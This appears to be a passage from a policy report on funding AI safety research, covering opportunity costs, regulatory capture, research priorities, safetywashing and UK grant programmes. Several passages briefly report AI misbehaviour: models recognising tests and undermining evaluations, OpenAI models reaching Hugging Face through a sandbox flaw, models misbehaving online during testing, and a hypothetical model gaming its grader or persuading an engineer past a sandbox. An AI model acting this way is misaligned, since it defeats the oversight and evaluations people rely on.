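Even if nobody is distracted from other problems, money spent on AI safety cannot be spent on anything else. The opportunity cost is the good it would have done in its best alternative use, which depends on what the next million dollars would achieve there. The size of a problem is a poor guide to this.

Shulman and Thornley propose a package that would spend most of its money on pandemic measures and about 3% on AI. They take their risk figures for the next century from Toby Ord: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the money were divided in proportion to these risks, AI would get more than half. Governments can spend very large sums on prototype vaccines, protective equipment and safer laboratories, but AI safety has far fewer people and projects ready to use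 the money, and once those have enough, additional funding achieves little, however large the danger.

Global health has the strongest competing claim. Charity evaluators such as GiveWell estimate that the best malaria programmes save a life for very roughly $5,000, so another $1 million saves about 200 people. To save as many on average, $1 million spent on preventing a catastrophe that would kill 5 billion people has to lower its probability by 1 in 25 million.

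The table compares this with the break-even test used earlier, which counted only American lives and valued each at $7 million.

| Chance of AI catastrophe per decade | Fraction of the risk that $1 million must remove to break even | Fraction it must remove to match malaria programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Low: 0.05% | 1 in 350,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Middle: 0.55% | 1 in 3.6 million | 1 in 140,000 |
| High: 2.2% | 1 in 14 million | 1 in 550,000 |

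To match the malaria programmes, AI safety research would have to reduce the risk about 26 times as much per dollar as it would to break even. The hypothetical research programme discussed earlier, which removed 1 part in 2 million of the risk for each million dollars, broke even on the middle and high estimates. It would save fewer lives per dollar than the malaria programmes on all three estimates, since even on the high one each million dollars would save about 55 people on average. Counting future generations would narrow the gap, and counting enough of them would reverse it. But researchers have measured the effect of bed nets in controlled trials, while the effect of AI research on the risk is a guess.

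The comparison with malaria programmes is a serious problem for anyone who says that AI safety is the best possible use of money. It matters less to most officials, because a government that cancels an AI programme rarely spends the savings on malaria clinics abroad. A domestic safety budget competes with crash barriers and cleaner air, which governments fund at millions of dollars per life saved. But a foreign-aid ministry or a philanthropist can choose between AI safety and malaria, and should take this harder comparison seriously.

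Climate policy falls in between. In 2023 American officials valued the worldwide damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at about $190, so a project that avoids a tonne for $50 returns nearly four times its cost. To match that, AI research would have to remove at most four times its break-even fraction of the risk, and possibly less, because the break-even test leaves out benefits to foreigners. The invented programme meets that standard on the high estimate but may fall short on the middle one.

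Pandemic preparedness competes with AI safety research for public money, but it also reduces some of the same risks. Wastewater monitoring can detect a new pathogen whether it came from nature, a laboratory accident or a terrorist using an AI model. Shulman and Thornley think such measures pay for themselves through their benefits in ordinary outbreaks. The next million spent on public health may therefore do more against AI-assisted biological weapons than another study of model safeguards would. AI safety research has a stronger claim to funding when the concern is loss of control over AI, because vaccines don't reduce that risk.

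### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Many of the people who warn about AI also sell it, and Bender suspects that their warnings are a sales pitch. She has said that companies use "AI" to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money", according to UW Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026). Investors may conclude that a product that might end the world is also very valuable.

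The more common accusation in Washington is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. The most prominent person making this accusation is David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar and now co-chair of the president's science and technology council. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’* (Kahn, 2026) reports his argument that Anthropic uses fear to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. The DMV, which licenses American drivers, is known for its queues, and Sacks expects AI models to wait in similar queues for approval while Chinese developers carry on.

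Sacks repeated the charge after Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined possible legislation in November 2026. Sacks wrote that testing and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but do not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Fixed costs do weigh more heavily on small companies. If an audit costs $5 million, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.01% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $10 million spends half.

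Amodei replies, according to Kahn, that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets, or cover only the most advanced models, so the start-up would pay nothing. Kahn adds that regulation need not end competition, since San Francisco inspects its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. This argument is weaker, because opening a restaurant does not require hundreds of millions of dollars.

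VandeHei and Allen undercut Amodei's reply by noting that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. A law that exempts small developers protects competition but does not address this danger, while a law that covers them brings back the fixed costs. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on an approval regime.

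The historical evidence for the accusation is mixed. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator, yet concedes that in recent decades technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. But *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) considers AI especially prone to regulatory capture, because the technology changes fast, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials who know little about it rely on those companies for expertise.

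This last point supports public research, because a government with its own scientists has less need to rely on a developer's claims about what a system can do. Research grants also give incumbents little protection from competition, because paying a university laboratory does not raise a start-up's costs. Companies might still have a selfish interest in public research, since taxpayers might pay for work the companies would otherwise have done themselves.

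A person's motive for making a claim affects how much the claim counts as evidence, but not whether it is true. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace, but allows that his concern may be genuine. If company heads would warn of catastrophe whether or not they saw any danger, their warnings are no evidence either way and should be ignored.

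Doing so leaves most of the case intact. The low estimate used here comes from superforecasters, and the break-in at Hugging Face embarrassed the company whose models carried it out. Swoboda and colleagues note that Hinton says he left Google partly so that he could criticise it freely. Gavin Baker, a technology investor, complained on Sacks's podcast that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI and feeding opposition to data centres, which is hard to explain if the warnings are advertising. By the same standard, Sacks's background in technology investment does not refute the argument about fixed costs.

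### What the public has agreed to

Supporters of AI safety often answer these objections by citing public opinion, such as the July 2023 poll in which 70% of US voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement. That poll is more than three years old, and its wording invites agreement. Respondents did not have to rank AI against pandemics, nuclear war, discrimination or lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment, from June 2024, gives more recent evidence of how Americans compare immediate and existential harms from AI, although its participants came from an online panel balanced only for gender and ideology. They thought immediate harms were much more likely and rated the two about equal in impact. People with those views could sincerely agree with the 2023 statement and still want most of the money to go to present harms.

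The 2026 Harvard study by Kestin and Soares examined how firmly people hold such views. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the case that advanced AI could cause extinction. Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Overall agreement with the statement started at 93%, so it had little room to rise, but *strong* agreement rose from 73% to 85%. Only about half of the roughly 180 attendees completed both surveys. Soares had co-written the book under discussion, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that respondents may have felt pressure to agree. The result shows that an hour of discussion can strengthen the views of a sympathetic audience, which is useful to campaigners, but it can't be generalized to the electorate.

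The pollsters didn't ask people what they would pay. A $1 billion programme costs about $3 per American, while the $100 billion a year that Jones calls easy to justify costs about $300. A voter who calls AI risk a priority might gladly pay the first and refuse the second. Pollsters could learn more by naming the sum, specifying which tax would rise or which programme would shrink, and letting people choose pandemic preparedness or enforcement of discrimination law instead. Until someone runs such a poll, the existing ones are stronger evidence of public support for modest spending than for large sacrifices.

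### Where the two agendas overlap

Officials can sometimes address present harms and the risk of catastrophe together. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage done by existing AI can make other catastrophes more likely or harder to handle. For instance, people who can no longer tell which health advice is real would cope worse with a pandemic.

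Some research helps with both present harms and future risks. Outsiders need access that the developer controls to test whether a model discriminates between job applicants or whether it helps with weapons. Methods for finding out why a model gave an answer help with both tests. Better defences for hospitals and power grids protect people from today's criminals as well as from future AI agents. The two camps also agree on some measures. Gebru, Bender and their colleagues supported the 2023 pause letter's request for watermarks and other ways to identify synthetic media, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

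The agendas compete over specialised work, which serves only one of them. Research on controlling systems far more capable than today's does nothing for someone the police arrested because of a faulty face match. Recovering stolen wages takes inspectors and lawyers but hardly any AI scientists. The two agendas also need different rules on openness, because victims of discrimination need published findings they can use in court, while a published test of weapons knowledge could help an attacker.

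They also compete when officials rank risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated the severity of AI risks on a five-point scale. Dangerous capabilities, which could cause mass harm through misuse or loss of control, averaged 3.49, and false or misleading information averaged 3.44. But the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm at 21.5% for the first and 12.8% for the second. An official who looks at average severity would treat the two about equally, while one who cares most about the worst outcomes would put dangerous capabilities first. Separate budgets make that choice visible. If a ministry pays for its AI safety institute by cutting the staff who enforce discrimination law, the critics are right that safety work is a distraction in that ministry, regardless of what newspaper readers think.

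## Which research to fund

A government with a budget for AI safety research still has to choose between kinds of work as different as testing a chatbot and proving a theorem. How much a grant achieves depends mainly on five things:

1. How much of the risk the area bears on. Work on misuse, for instance, may do nothing about loss of control.
2. Whether companies would do the work anyway. If they would, the grant has no additionality, meaning that it brings about nothing new.
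3. Whether anyone can recognise progress. Without an agreed sign of success, a funder can't tell good projects from bad ones or know when to stop.
4. How long results take. A method that arrives after the dangerous systems do is no use against them.
5. How much capability spillover the work causes.

The first four factors multiply, so a very low value for one makes the others almost irrelevant. Spillover is a harm to weigh against the product of the four.

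An official should also check that the problem is a lack of research. Casper and Mindermann describe the science of preventing AI-made child sexual abuse images as comparatively mature. The obstacle is that developers have not agreed on standards or adopted the methods, and another research grant would not change that.

### What the experts recommend

The most widely endorsed list of topics is the 2026 Singapore Consensus, for which Casper and Mindermann were lead writers. The writers compiled a draft from the *International AI Safety Report* and other recent priority lists. They sent it to a 14-member steering committee and everyone attending a meeting in Singapore on 18 and 19 May 2026, then revised it over several rounds of comments. Nobody voted on the topics or scored them. Contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and officials from the British,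 Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes.

The list has four main areas. Risk assessment measures what systems can do and how likely they are to cause harm. Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it, and checking that it behaves as specified. Control means monitoring a running system and stepping in when it misbehaves. Societal resilience prepares the rest of society for failures that the other three areas don't prevent.

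The first edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), covered only the first three areas. It drew on over 100 experts from 11 countries, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. Casper and Mindermann added the fourth area because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They also gave more weight to three problems that had become more serious within a year: open-weight models were only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, models had begun to recognise when they were being tested, and developers were using AI to supervise AI. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents.

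Casper and Mindermann found a high level of agreement about priorities, but they acknowledge that some contributors disagreed about how to rank them. They do not record which topics were in dispute or who took which side. The document covers about 20 topics, each with its own open problems, so it helps funders identify reasonable research to support but offers little help in deciding what to fund first.

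*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) attempted to rank 105 research areas. It invited 515 researchers, of whom 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents rated each area's importance and tractability from 1 to 5. An area was important if success would significantly reduce the risk of AI harms that kill more than 100 people or cost more than $10 billion, and tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Multiplying the two average ratings gives a "promise" score out of 25.

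| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 |
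| 44 | Restricting access to a model's internal parameters | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |
| 45 | AI designs that allow proofs of safety | 3.92 | 3.33 | 13.06 |

The exact order of the research areas in the survey means little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all three gave it a 5. One more rating of 3 would have dropped it to joint fourth. Respondents were also rating fields they had chosen as their own, which gave them a reason to rate those fields highly. The broad pattern is more reliable. Nine of the top 15 areas involve evaluation, detection or monitoring, and abstract theory came near the bottom. But the definition of tractability favours this result, because few theories produce useful results within two years.

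The Federation of American Scientists' memo *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* recommends that the US government prioritise understanding and testing the abilities that emerge in larger models, securing AI hardware and infrastructure, and preparing for a world with many AI agents. Its description of hardware security matches the survey's almost word for word, so it is not independent support for the survey. The memo adds multi-year work on defences against hostile states to the list of things that companies are likely to neglect. It also gives a further reason why they neglect accidents among many agents: nobody is clearly liable for them.

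The memo and the survey are compatible on hardware security, even though the survey's respondents rated it as important but hard to advance. Ten million dollars would achieve little in this area, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments should fund it, since they can pay for larger and longer programmes.

### Three areas compared

Evaluations, interpretability and mathematical guarantees do well on different criteria. The entries below are judgements, and a specialist could reasonably move several of them.

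| Criterion | Evaluations | Interpretability | Mathematical guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk it bears on | Misuse and loss of control, if someone acts on the results | Mainly loss of control | Potentially much of loss of control |
| Would companies do it anyway? | Much of it | A good deal | Little |
| Can anyone recognise progress? | Partly | With difficulty | Yes, for the property proved |
| Time to results | Months | Some now, most in years | Probably a decade or more for whole systems |
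| Capability spillover | Low to moderate | Moderate | Low |

**Evaluations** can produce results quickly, and Casper and Mindermann think better tests for dangerous capabilities may be critical within months. But a good result is hard to interpret. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that safety research has to show what nobody can make a system do, whereas most AI research has to show what a system can do. If a model passes all of 3,000 tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a model that people use a million times a day would fail about a thousand times a day. This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use.

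Safety tests are less reliable when models can recognise them. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that its tests of Claude Opus 4.6 could not provide reliable evidence of alignment, because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Funding more tests of the same kind would achieve little. Public money is better spent on tests that models can't distinguish from ordinary work, and on tests that developers would prefer to avoid, since O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer facing regulation can gain from understating what its model can do.

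**Interpretability** becomes more valuable as models get better at recognising tests, because its evidence does not come from behaviour alone. Companies already do much of this research, and some use it in audits before release. But progress is hard to judge, and Casper and Mindermann say it is unclear whether methods that analyse a model's inner mechanisms beat simpler ones. A funder could test this by planting hidden flaws in models and having teams search for them, some with access to the internals and some without. The survey's respondents also thought $10 million for interpretability would help most if spent on this kind of validation. They were less hopeful about a full account of how models reason, which they rated 5 for importance but only 3.5 for tractability.

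**Mathematical guarantees** are proofs that a system, or the software around it, will stay within stated limits. The goal is to give numerical safety assurances like those engineers give for jet engines and nuclear reactors. Existing methods cannot give strong assurances about how a frontier model will behave, but researchers can already prove some properties of smaller pieces of software, such as parts of a sandbox. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face through a software flaw that a fully verified sandbox should not have had. But a proof covers only what somebody specified, so proving that an agent cannot write files outside its sandbox does not rule out the agent persuading an engineer to do it.

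Respondents ranked designs that allow such proofs 45th, but that was in early 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems later that year. The systems have become much better at mathematics since then. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, the main difficulty will be deciding what to prove.

Evaluations need public money less because their quick, visible results appeal to companies as well as to governments. Public money for work on guarantees is more likely to fund research that would not otherwise happen, because that work is slow and may fail.

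The best choice of research can depend on when a funder expects dangerous AI systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two programmes cost the same. One produces evaluations that remove 1% of the remaining risk from year 2 onwards, with a 30% chance that nobody else would have produced them. The other has a 5% chance of producing guarantees that remove 10% of the remaining risk from year 15, with a 90% chance that nobody else would have done so. If the risk falls evenly over the years to 2100, the evaluations remove about 0.29% of the total on average and the guarantees 0.36%. If half the risk falls in the first 15 years, the evaluations do better, removing 0.28% against 0.23%. A funder should therefore state when it expects dangerous systems before it compares proposals.

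### Safety research that speeds up AI

Some critics object that safety research makes AI advance faster, and others object that much of it is capability research under another name. Both groups can cite training on human feedback, which safety researchers helped to develop. It made chatbots more likely to do what users asked, which also made them good enough to sell.

The main evidence on relabelling comes from *Safetywashing* (2024), in which Ren, Basart and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the single scale on which the models differed most, and took each model's position on it as its capability score. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test results.

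Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, a standard test of some property related to safety. They scored every benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model, and measured how closely the two rankings matched, from 100% for the same order to −100% for the reverse. Tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark whose correlation with capability is near or above that figure measures much the same thing as those tests.

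| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowing everyday moral rules | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resisting automated attacks on safeguards | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
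| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

In one study, scores on about half of the AI safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. A company can raise these scores just by training a larger model, then present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues, who conducted the study, call this "safetywashing" and warn that researchers seeking grants have a similar incentive to describe capability work as safety work.

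The choice of measure can matter more than the topic. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, adds the squared gap between confidence and accuracy to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the accuracy. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is always certain but right 90% of the time scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, which is the better score, even though its confidence is further from its accuracy. In the study, the Brier score on a general-knowledge test had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of the confidence gap alone had a 20.1% correlation.

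These results are good evidence that many popular benchmarks cannot show whether a grant improved safety, but weaker evidence that the research behind them is useless. A method might make a particular model more truthful without making it more capable, even if truthfulness usually rises with capability across models. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to stop comparing methods on the same model once a benchmark becomes popular. Their conclusion that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to research goes too far, because existing tests could fail to separate alignment from capability even if the two are different. The study also leaves out areas without established benchmarks, and all its models date from 2024 or earlier.

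It is most useful for a funder to know which problems get worse as models become more capable. A property that improves as models grow may not need a grant. Sycophancy and knowledge of weapons, however, increased in more capable models, and problems like these are likely to persist unless somebody works on them.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found technical and conceptual weaknesses. They recommend drawing on established risk management and using measures that express probabilities of harm. Casper and Mindermann repeat the warning about safetywashing for scalable oversight, which uses weaker overseers to supervise stronger AI systems, because the same methods could help a company build systems that people cannot reliably monitor.

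*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would pay only for projects whose correlation with capability, measured by Ren and colleagues' method, stayed below a threshold. This rule would be hard to apply because the method measures benchmarks rather than projects, and a proof or a theory may have no benchmark. Applicants could also choose whichever benchmark showed the lowest correlation. The fund would do better to ask about the correlation on its application form than to set a threshold.

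None of these studies measures how much safety research speeds up AI, but a rough calculation is possible. AI investment is about $310 billion a year, or about $1 billion every 28 hours. A $1 billion safety programme that advanced capabilities as much as ordinary investment does would therefore bring dangerous systems forward by a little over a day. If an extra year of preparation would lower the risk by a tenth, losing that time would add about 1 part in 3,100 to the risk. This is slightly more than the 1 part in 3,600 that the programme has to remove to break even on the middle estimate. If the programme advanced capabilities only a tenth as much, the added risk would be about a ninth of the required reduction, which is tolerable. The calculation may understate the spillover, though, because much AI investment pays for buildings and chips, while one good research idea can spread to every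 company.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that alignment techniques for controlling an AI system's behaviour precisely may also make it more useful to malicious users. It recommends that every technical alignment paper include a short assessment of this danger, and that more research go into ways to prevent an AI takeover without giving users such precise control. A funder could ask for the same assessment before awarding a grant.

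### Whether money can help before anyone knows what works

A sceptic could accept all these criteria but argue that nobody can apply the first. If researchers do not know how a catastrophe would happen, they cannot know which work would prevent it. On this view, funders should wait until the problem is clearer.

One reply is to fund several approaches at once. Ten independent lines of research, each with a 5% chance of success, have about a 40% chance of producing at least one success. But the lines may not be independent. If all ten rely on the same uncertain assumption about how future AI will work, the chance that any succeeds may be little better than 5%. Funding more lines also does not help if none of them addresses the danger.

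The same problem affects safeguards in use. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, 1 dangerous action in 1,000 gets past all three. But if half of each safeguard's misses come from a weakness all three share, such as trusting the model's own account of its reasoning, about 1 in 20 gets through. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether leading alignment techniques share failures of this kind. It treats monitoring and adversarial testing as promising complements to techniques that shape a model during training, because they work differently. A good research portfolio therefore needs approaches that would fail for different reasons, and covering different topics doesn't guarantee that.

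Another reply is that early work makes later work possible. Researchers need years of training, and they need tools and test methods before they can respond to a new danger. Delay also reduces the value of safety knowledge, as in Gan's model. Early projects can also show funders which directions deserve more money and which to abandon. Casper and Mindermann describe two attempts to keep dangerous knowledge out of open-weight models. In one experiment, filtering information about biological hazards out of the training data made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning it as methods applied after training did. Techniques for making a finished model "unlearn" such knowledge withstood only a few hundred steps of deliberate retraining.

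That example concerns misuse, where researchers can describe the harm and attempt it under safe conditions. The objection is stronger against research on loss of control by systems that do not yet exist. Lessons from present models may not apply to future ones, and researchers trained on safety grants may leave to build more capable systems. Waiting would not by itself show which approach works, so a better response to these problems is to start with small grants and require each project to state what result would show that its approach was wrong.

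### People, computing power and automated research

O'Brien and colleagues list a shortage of skilled researchers among the field's main constraints, and some of their respondents said the main problem was a lack of money for the best people. AI has since taken over part of the work. Casper and Mindermann report that in 2026 developers use their internal models throughout their organisations, including to develop new models and automate safety evaluations.

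AI is widely used in safety research, but people are still needed to choose the question, notice errors and decide what a result means. When models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful. Projects also involve many tasks. If ten tasks had to succeed in a row, each with a 50% chance and nobody correcting mistakes, the project would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts.

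Heavy use of AI also raises the cost of each researcher. If a researcher costs $250,000 a year and uses another $250,000 worth of AI, $10 million would employ 10 researchers for two years instead of 20. Those 10 might well achieve more than 20 without AI, but a public grant that covered only salaries would leave its researchers without tools that those at the companies have. O'Brien and colleagues also think limited access to advanced models may be holding research back, and they recommend subsidising it. For outside researchers, computing power and access to models may now be as scarce as ordinary research labour. The scarcest people are probably those experienced enough to judge work done by AI.

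Companies have the computing power but also have other uses for it. In Gan's starting case, capability research gets 50% of a company's computing power, customers get 45% and safety gets 5%. If the company doubled safety's share by taking the extra 5% from customers, their service would fall by a ninth and new capabilities would arrive on the same dates. Taking the 5% from capability research would slow progress. That would give safety researchers more time, but each model would stay in use for longer and have more opportunities to cause harm.

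Supporters of automated safety research argue that there is little alternative, because safety will fall behind if AI speeds up capability research while people do safety research by hand. Thousands of agents could search for weaknesses in a new model in the weeks before its release, which no human team could do. However, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that faster development also leaves AI less time to help. If companies replace their systems twice as fast, each generation has half as long to work on safety before a more capable one arrives. Competition also encourages companies to assign most of their AI labour to capabilities.

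A deeper problem is that AI may speed up capability research more than safety research. Models improve fastest on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and much capability research fits this description because a computer can measure whether a new method raises a score. Safety research often has to establish that something will *not* happen. A model that has learned to please its grader might produce convincing safety studies that miss the danger without a reviewer noticing. Casper and Mindermann add that nobody has verified that the AI systems developers use as overseers are aligned. They want companies to measure whether automated safety work is keeping pace with automated capability work.

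Relying on AI for research is most defensible where people can check the result without trusting the system that produced it. Other researchers can repeat an attack on a safeguard to see whether it works, and a small, well-tested program can check a long proof whatever the motives of the proof's author. Public funders could pay for AI to do a large amount of this work. They should fund much less automated work on questions such as whether a model's aims are safe, unless the grant also pays for experts with enough time to examine the answers.

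## Public institutes and grant programmes

A government can fund AI safety research in four main ways: employing experts to test AI systems, awarding grants to outside researchers, backing a few risky projects through a specialised agency, or giving researchers free computing power. Much of the evidence on how these methods succeed and fail comes from Britain, because it uses all four.

### Employing the testers

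The 2025 spending review gave Britain's AI Security Institute £240 million, according to *UK spending review*, a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The Treasury added £120 million in October 2026. The institute employs over 100 technical experts, including former senior staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), argues for such a body by recalling the early factory laws. Parliament had passed laws to protect child workers, he says, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 the government therefore created an inspectorate, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. A ministry without its own AI experts is in much the same position as Parliament was before 1833, because it can ban dangerous models but has to rely on developers to identify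 them.

An institute with permanent staff can also answer a minister's question in weeks, which a grant programme cannot do. For example, the AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Officials can use this gap as a rough estimate of how long the country has to prepare after a dangerous ability appears in a closed model before anyone can download a model that has it. The institute is also working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

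The main weakness of a testing institute is that it depends on developers to give it models to test. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute in early September 2026. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Anthropic declined again later that month, and the institute was reportedly not going to get OpenAI's new models either. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that the White House wanted an American review to come first, "because they're American companies".

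Washington had dropped its objection by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), and a day later the Cabinet Office announced that the institute was evaluating the newest models. The interruption lasted only about a month, but during that time the best-funded testing institute with available figures could not count on access to the models it most needed to test, and a larger budget would not have changed that.

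A subtler danger is that the testers become too friendly with the companies. The institute has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, whose models it also tests. When ministers renamed the institute in 2025, the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* warned that superficial checks could clear systems before they were ready, and asked for evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships". Complete insulation is impossible while testing is voluntary, because the institute needs the companies' goodwill to get access, which gives it a reason to keep its criticism mild.

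Testing also carries some risk. The British institute paused some of its tests and tightened its procedures after models misbehaved online during testing, according to Eastern Eye.

Outsiders could spot most of these failures if the institute published a few facts about each major model: when the testers got access, how many days they had, how many serious weaknesses they found, and how many the developer fixed before release. The institute wouldn't have to describe the weaknesses. Its entries would increasingly be blank if it was losing access, and if it was too friendly with developers, it would report weaknesses that nobody fixed, or none at all.

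### The October 2026 package

The extra £120 million was part of a larger announcement of AI security funding, which newspapers put at about £600 million. The table groups the items listed in Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026), which total £621 million.

| Purpose | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Defence against biological threats | £165 million | 27% |
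| Cyber defence | £130 million | 21% |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | 19% |
| Investment in British AI companies, research and procurement contracts | £120 million | 19% |
| Regional projects, economic research, chip design training and a prize | £86 million | 14% |

About two-thirds of the package is for security, but most of that pays for defences rather than research on AI systems. The largest item, defence against biological threats, includes a £100 million laboratory that will use AI to detect them. The cyber money will partly pay for AI tools that find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

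These may be good purchases, since such defences do not depend on a developer's cooperation. But comparisons of countries' spending on AI safety research should use the £120 million, perhaps with part of the research contracts, rather than the £600 million. By Budget day, four days later, the total had grown to more than £700 million, which *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) describes as "for AI safety and British tech firms", and this larger figure is an even worse measure of spending on safety research.

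### Open grants

In an open grant programme, a government announces a topic and lets anyone eligible propose a project. Britain's largest for AI safety research is the Alignment Project, which the AI Security Institute runs. It started on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million, according to the institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). Researchers had six weeks to apply. By the time the institute announced the winners in February 2026, new partners had raised the total to £27 million.

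The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how the projects were selected. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. The shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to improve their plans with help from a researcher the institute assigned to them. Expert reviewers and a moderation board chose the final 60.

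At most 7.5% of applicants (60 out of 800) got a grant, although 59% of those on the shortlist did. The mean award was £450,000 (£27 million divided by 60), within a range of £50,000 to £1 million. At that average, funding all 101 shortlisted projects would have cost about £45 million, £18 million more than the programme had.

The £18 million figure probably overstates how much good research went unfunded. Reviewers had read the full proposals of the 41 that missed out and preferred the other 60, so the 41 were probably weaker on average. Some may have found money elsewhere, given that private donors expected to give this field about $1.8 billion in 2026. As for the 700 or so that never reached the shortlist, a call offering up to £1 million will attract many people whose work is only loosely connected with alignment, so the number of applications is a much better measure of demand for money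 than of the supply of good ideas.

At the average award, the fund's original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects. When the fund grew, the institute found another 27 that it considered worth funding, which suggests that good proposals did not run out at 33. If the institute published the reviewers' scores for the other 41 proposals, without names, another funder could see how many of those were also good.

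The AI Security Institute's Systemic Safety Grants, an earlier and smaller British programme, were about as selective as the Alignment Project. They drew over 300 applications, of which reviewers shortlisted 82 and the institute funded 20, or less than 7%. With such low success rates, researchers spend a lot of time on unsuccessful applications. If each of the 740 unsuccessful applicants to the Alignment Project spent one week on the forms, together they spent about 16 years of working time.

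Open grants are best at reaching people the funder would never have thought of hiring. One Alignment Project grant went to a team led by Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, economists who study how rules and information shape behaviour. They will apply tools from that field to the control of AI systems. Another went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who want to make the outcome of training easier to predict. Neither team was likely to take a job in the British government, so a testing institute without a grant programme would not have had their help.

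The method is slow, however. Nearly seven months passed between the launch and the awards. At the pace METR has since reported, the length of the tasks AI models can complete almost quadruples in that time. A proposal to study the weaknesses of current models could therefore be out of date before the money arrives, so grants are better suited to questions that will still matter in three years.

Grant programmes also suit researchers only if the funder offers further rounds. In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round that summer in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By August the AI Security Institute had changed the programme's website, *The Alignment Project*, to state that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants. The institute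 gave no reason for the change.

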